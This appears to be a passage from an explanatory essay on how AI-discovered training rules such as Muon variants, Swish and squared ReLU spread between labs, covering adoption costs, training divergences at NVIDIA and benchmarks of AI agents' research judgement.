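In the most carefully tuned comparison, Muon's speedup shrank as models grew, but gains don't always shrink with scale. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) tested a human-designed recipe on six NVIDIA models, from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. The recipe keeps weight vectors and activations at a fixed length, and changes the optimiser and learning-rate schedule to suit. Its validation loss was 3.4% below the AdamW baseline's on the smallest model and 3.0% below on the largest, where it matched the baseline with about half as many tokens. The result is weak evidence about the optimiser alone, because the recipe changed so much at once.

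The same ladder contains a detail that matters more as models grow. The constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator, $\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon$, should hardly affect the result at its usual value of $10^{-8}$. But the median $\sqrt{\hat v}$ at the end of training was $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ on the 7-billion-parameter model and $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$ on the 30-billion one. For a typical parameter, $\epsilon$ would therefore shrink Adam's step to

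$$\frac{2.1}{2.1+10} \approx 17\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1.0}{1.0+10} \approx 9\%$$

of its intended size. Softening this effect saved Loshchilov and Ginsburg 15% to 20% of the training tokens on models of up to 7 billion parameters. An agent that searched only on a tiny model, where gradients are probably larger, could easily miss it.

### The cost of switching

Suppose a training run costs \$500 million, testing a new method costs \$10 million, and the gain has a 30% chance of surviving the tests. These figures are illustrative. If the gain disappears, the lab keeps its old method and has lost \$10 million. If it survives, the method saves a share $s$ of the cost of each of $n$ runs. The lab breaks even when

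$$0.3 \times 500 \times s \times n = 10, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{10}{150\,n}$$

A method used in one run must therefore save 6.7% to break even, while one used in three runs must save only 2.2% on each. On the larger models in academic tests, Muon's 1.1x speedup saved about 6% to 7% after accounting for its extra computation. On these assumptions, Muon would roughly break even over one run and produce a clear net saving over three.

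A new rule can also fail during a run after passing every test. If it adds a probability $q$ of a failure that wastes a fraction $\ell$ of the run, the required saving rises by about $q\ell$.

| Added risk in each run | Saving needed, one run | Saving needed, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| 2% risk of losing the whole run | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| 2% risk of losing 5% of the run | 6.8% | 2.3% |

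A 2% chance of losing a whole training run nearly doubles the saving that a new algorithm must offer over three runs to be worth adopting. The same chance of a small loss hardly changes the saving needed, so adoption depends heavily on whether engineers can rescue a failing run.

NVIDIA managed this twice with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), training first diverged after about 8 trillion tokens. The team had started summing some gradients in 16-bit precision to speed up the run, and this lost small contributions to the output layer. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and restoring 32-bit precision fixed the problem.

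The second divergence came at about 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA never found the cause. The team returned to a checkpoint at about 15 trillion, began lowering the learning rate early and shortened the planned run to 20 trillion tokens. The repeated training was about 5% of the final run, but that figure excludes the investigation and the planned training that NVIDIA dropped.

A new update rule could fail just as late in training, although neither of these failures came from one. Testing a rule for 8 trillion tokens would be too expensive. Activations in the model's early layers had also grown in a way that NVIDIA hadn't seen in the two smaller models of the same family, so success in smaller models can't rule out problems in the largest one.

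The first lab to use a method takes most of this risk. Once it publishes a successful run, other labs can raise their estimate of the chance of success. If that estimate rises from 30% to 60%, the saving needed in one run falls from 6.7% to 3.3%. Later users can also reduce the work of switching, as DeepSeek did by rescaling Muon's updates so that it could reuse its AdamW settings.

### Checking a small gain

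Savings of this size correspond to tiny differences in loss. Loshchilov and Ginsburg use a reference curve on which loss is proportional to $C^{-0.054}$, where $C$ is compute, so a method that saves a share $s$ of compute multiplies the loss at equal compute by $(1-s)^{0.054}$. A 6.7% saving lowers the loss by 0.37%, and a 2.2% saving lowers it by 0.12%.

A lab can detect such differences on small models by repeating each run. In the optimiser speedrun, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.04% of the loss. RS-MR's 0.57% lead over Muon would be equivalent to about 10% of the compute on the same curve, enough to justify tests if it held at full size. But nobody trains a \$500 million model several times with each optimiser, so the lab has to extrapolate from small ones.

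Results from other labs help an algorithm spread because they are less likely to share one team's tuning mistakes. DeepSeek tested a version of Muon that Zhipu had used for GLM-5 and that orthogonalises each attention head's matrix separately. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that this version beat ordinary Muon, and cites GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as further support.

An AI-invented formula could go through the same checks, even if nobody understood why it worked. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that people may find the results of automated research harder to understand and its errors harder to notice. For an optimiser, this would matter most when a training run fails, so a lab has good reason to prefer a rule it can understand to a slightly better one that it can't debug.

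### Fit with existing systems

The same rule can take up a much larger share of training time at one lab than at another. *Dion3* (2026) estimates this share for Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration in two idealised set-ups. It is 2% for Kimi K2 on very efficient infrastructure, where most of the optimiser's work happens while the chips are busy with something else, and 17% in the other set-up.

Suppose Muon needs 1.1 times fewer steps than AdamW, and AdamW's own computation is negligible. With the 2% set-up, the whole run takes

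$$\frac{1}{1.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.93$$

times as long as with AdamW, a saving of 7%. With the 17% set-up it takes about 1.10 times as long, so a lab that measured only steps would make its training slower.

Agents such as AlphaEvolve are making it easier for labs to rewrite their systems, so poor fit may become a smaller obstacle, at least for rules that mainly require code changes. It will remain an obstacle for rules that need more memory or more traffic between chips than the hardware allows.

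### Swish

Swish and squared ReLU are activation functions, the simple functions that a layer applies to each of its numbers. They are part of the architecture, so they aren't learning algorithms, but they show how widely a component found by a machine can spread.

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, adapted the method of Neural Optimizer Search to activation functions. They tried every candidate in small search spaces, and used a neural network to propose candidates only in large ones. The winner was

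$$\text{Swish}(x) = x\,\sigma(\beta x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta$ is fixed or learned in training. The table compares it, with $\beta = 1$, to ReLU and squared ReLU.

| Input | ReLU | Swish | Squared ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.24 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.86 | 9 |

Replacing ReLU with Swish took one line of code and raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points on one model and 0.6 on another. For comparison, a year of work on the second model's architecture had gained 1.3 points.

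Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that Elfwing and colleagues had already designed the $\beta = 1$ form of Swish, now usually called SiLU, for reinforcement learning. The search added the adjustable $\beta$ and evidence that the function worked well in many settings, though on CIFAR-10, fixing $\beta$ at 1 did as well as learning it. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search, but credits Elfwing and colleagues with the $\beta = 1$ form.

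The simple form is the one that spread. In 2020 Noam Shazeer combined it with a gate to make SwiGLU:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(xW_{\text{up}} \odot \text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

SwiGLU uses two matrices to turn the input $x$ into two lists of numbers. One list passes through SiLU and then multiplies the other, entry by entry, so it can strengthen or suppress each value. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted function of its type in modern language models, and names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. The search probably helped make the function popular, but language models might have ended up using it anyway.

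SwiGLU may be replaced. *PowLU* (2026) proposes an alternative meant to make pretraining more stable and tests it on models with up to 124 billion parameters.

### Squared ReLU

Squared ReLU has a clearer claim to machine discovery. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) evolved about 25,000 programs, each defining the repeated block of a language model. The search started from the standard transformer because 78% of random programs of similar length couldn't train for even five minutes. Each program's score was its perplexity after a fixed amount of computing time, so a change that slowed each training step could still improve the score if the model learned enough more per step.

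The winning program contained many changes, some of them useless, such as multiplying internal values by −1.12. David So and colleagues removed one change at a time and found that two produced most of the gain. Squaring the output of ReLU helped more than the other change, which added a small convolution to the attention layers. They knew of earlier work on similar polynomial activation functions, but believed they were the first to show that one was useful in transformers.

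At 537 million parameters, Primer needed 4.2 times less compute than the original T5, an older Google model, to reach the same quality. It needed half the compute of a stronger baseline that already used SwiGLU. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed a third of the compute of a transformer similar to GPT-3. Primer combines several changes, so squared ReLU accounts for only part of these savings.

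NVIDIA has since used the function in several generations of its Nemotron models. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) cites the Primer paper as its source, an unusually direct link between an automated search and a production model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists it for a model with 31.6 billion parameters, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg describe it as part of the Nemotron 3 architecture. The function is also in the standard model of the nanoGPT speedrun, according to *BitSparse* (2026), so the agents that searched for better optimisers in 2026 were training a network that already included a component found by automated search.

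The function also turns every negative input into exactly zero, which helps because software can store zeros compactly. *BitSparse* found that about 93% of the activations it measured in an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model were zeros. But squaring makes large values much larger. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) found that squaring amplified spikes in a small model, and that capping activations at 50 removed the spikes without harm.

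Loshchilov and Ginsburg provide the best evidence against squared ReLU. In their fixed-length version of the Nemotron models, SwiGLU had a lower loss at every size. Its advantage in training loss grew from 0.42% at 1 billion parameters to 0.99% at 30 billion, which they estimate is equivalent to 15% to 20% of pretraining after allowing for slower steps. Earlier work by So and colleagues found the opposite on ordinary transformers. Which function is better may depend on the rest of the architecture, or squared ReLU's advantage may disappear at larger sizes. NVIDIA's adoption of squared ReLU therefore doesn't prove that the search found the best function for large models.

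### Why an activation function is easier to adopt

A new activation function is easier for a lab to adopt than a new optimiser. An activation function acts on each number separately, so it works however the lab divides its matrices among chips. It also stores nothing between steps and usually has no settings to tune. An optimiser carries running averages through the whole run, and switching to a new one often requires changing the learning rate and weight decay. NVIDIA's choices are consistent with this, since its Nemotron family adopted a machine-found activation function but kept a human-designed optimiser. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports training with AdamW for 25 trillion tokens.

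An activation function is in one way a bigger commitment than an optimiser, because everyone who runs the finished model must compute the activation, while only those who train it further need the optimiser. Popular activation functions have an advantage because serving systems already include code for them. *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026), for example, compares its own code with the SwiGLU routines in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used systems for serving models.

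An activation function is much harder to hide than an optimiser. A company that releases a model's weights must also say which activation the model uses, or nobody can run it. Running the model doesn't require the optimiser's formula, so the company can keep that secret.

### Papers, people and rediscovery

The best-documented way for a training rule to spread is through published reports. Zhipu described its head-by-head version of Muon in February 2026, and by September DeepSeek was using it in a new model. Open code speeds up adoption because a lab can test a rule in its own system without first working out details missing from the report.

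Algorithms can also spread when researchers change employers. Keller Jordan, who led Muon's development, joined OpenAI, and two of DiscoRL's developers left Google DeepMind for a startup. A researcher could remember Lion's three-line rule after changing jobs, but not the 754,778 parameters of DiscoRL's meta-network. Public records don't show which unpublished rules, if any, these researchers took with them.

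Secrecy may give less protection when several labs are searching. Swish and SiLU were the same function, found by a machine and by people at around the same time. In 2026, three groups' agents all ended up normalising Muon's momentum before orthogonalising it, though they had access to much of the same published work. Suppose each of four rivals has an independent 20% chance of rediscovering a secret rule within a year. The chance that at least one does is

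$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$$

and if that lab publishes, every lab learns the rule. Rediscovery alone would leave outsiders no wiser, because each lab could keep the same rule secret.

Labs have reasons to withhold information about how far they have automated research, as well as their formulas. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track this automation, but accept that some figures may be too commercially sensitive to share with anyone except auditors or governments. Such reports could show that agents design training rules, but they need not contain enough detail for a competitor to copy one.

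### How good is agents' judgement?

Agents can now produce far more candidate rules than a lab can test at scale, so someone has to choose well which ones to test. In the example above, the 30% chance that a gain survives depends on how good those choices are. If only 10% of the methods tested at scale survive, each survivor must save 20% to break even in one run.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments for a problem they are given. Its eight tasks included pretraining a language model and selecting its training data. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent always ran them, using a single H100 for up to 40 GPU-hours. At least two of 24 human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the baseline. If that expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model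 took 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost \$282 on average, including GPU time, compared with \$9,123 for the experts'. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. A lab choosing a rule for a \$500 million run would care more about final quality than about saving a few GPU-hours in the search.

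The tasks also gave a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were worse than experts at deciding whether a result was real. The best experts first measured how much results varied between runs and ignored gains smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed.

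Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 submissions by AI models, none of which contained a component missing from the published literature. Most of the successful ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so 40 GPU-hours on a fixed task may be a poor setting for invention.

In the shadow evaluations of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had more freedom and did much worse. They tackled the questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers gave the agents' work overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers liked some of the directions the agents proposed, but the agents soon dropped these after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budget for model use. AI reviewers pointed out many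 of the same flaws the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

The agents in those two tests ran on Opus 4.8. In TasteVal, the same model had a multiplier of 0.84, not clearly different from the best experts. The contrast therefore seems to come more from the type of task than from the model. *rTaste* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that TasteVal gives the agent its problem. However, the shadow evaluations covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work.

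Models are also weak at choosing among proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Judging optimisers may be easier, because a small experiment can settle many disagreements.

An agent searching for a better optimiser has a fixed problem and can score each attempt quickly, so TasteVal is a better guide than the shadow evaluations to how well it will do. The researchers who ran the shadow evaluations are known sceptics of rapid self-improvement, but even they expect quick progress where success is easy to verify. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives efficiency as an example. The shadow evaluations are more relevant to whether an agent would think of searching somewhere new, or would know when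 a promising rule deserved a \$10 million test.

### A common algorithm or a common practice

Labs with similar agents, the same published papers and the same measure of success may well find similar rules, but they may also find rules that suit only their own models. *Optimizing Neural Networks through Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization* (2023) points out that only two of the eight best activation functions from the search that produced Swish consistently beat ReLU across tasks, and that automated search makes it easy to specialise.

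DeepSeek's optimiser combines a widely shared algorithm with a variant suited to its own architecture. For most weight matrices, the company uses Muon, as several rivals do, but without Moonshot's QK-Clip. For the Engram parameters, a new part of its architecture, it uses a variant that replaces Newton–Schulz with Sinkhorn balancing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that this variant needs less memory than Adam and works better. A lab without Engram parameters would have little use for the variant, even if it had the full formula.

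AI agents strengthen the case for specialised rules by reducing the work needed to find them. When finding a rule took thousands of chip-days or years of expert work, it made sense to share one that worked fairly well everywhere. If an agent can adapt an optimiser to a new architecture in a few days, a lab may gain more from its own search than from copying a competitor's result. Reactive Optimizers takes specialisation further, with a rule that changes during a single run.

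A shared rule still has advantages that a private one lacks. Other labs find its failures, libraries support it, and new employees already know how to use it. The \$10 million test also costs the same whether a rule will serve one architecture or ten. These advantages favour a common base, such as Muon, that each lab modifies in its own way.

If that pattern holds, the practice of using agents to improve training rules will probably spread further than any single rule the agents invent. Agents could then be changing the optimiser at every leading lab, even if no AI-invented algorithm met the test of documented use in most of those labs' flagship runs.
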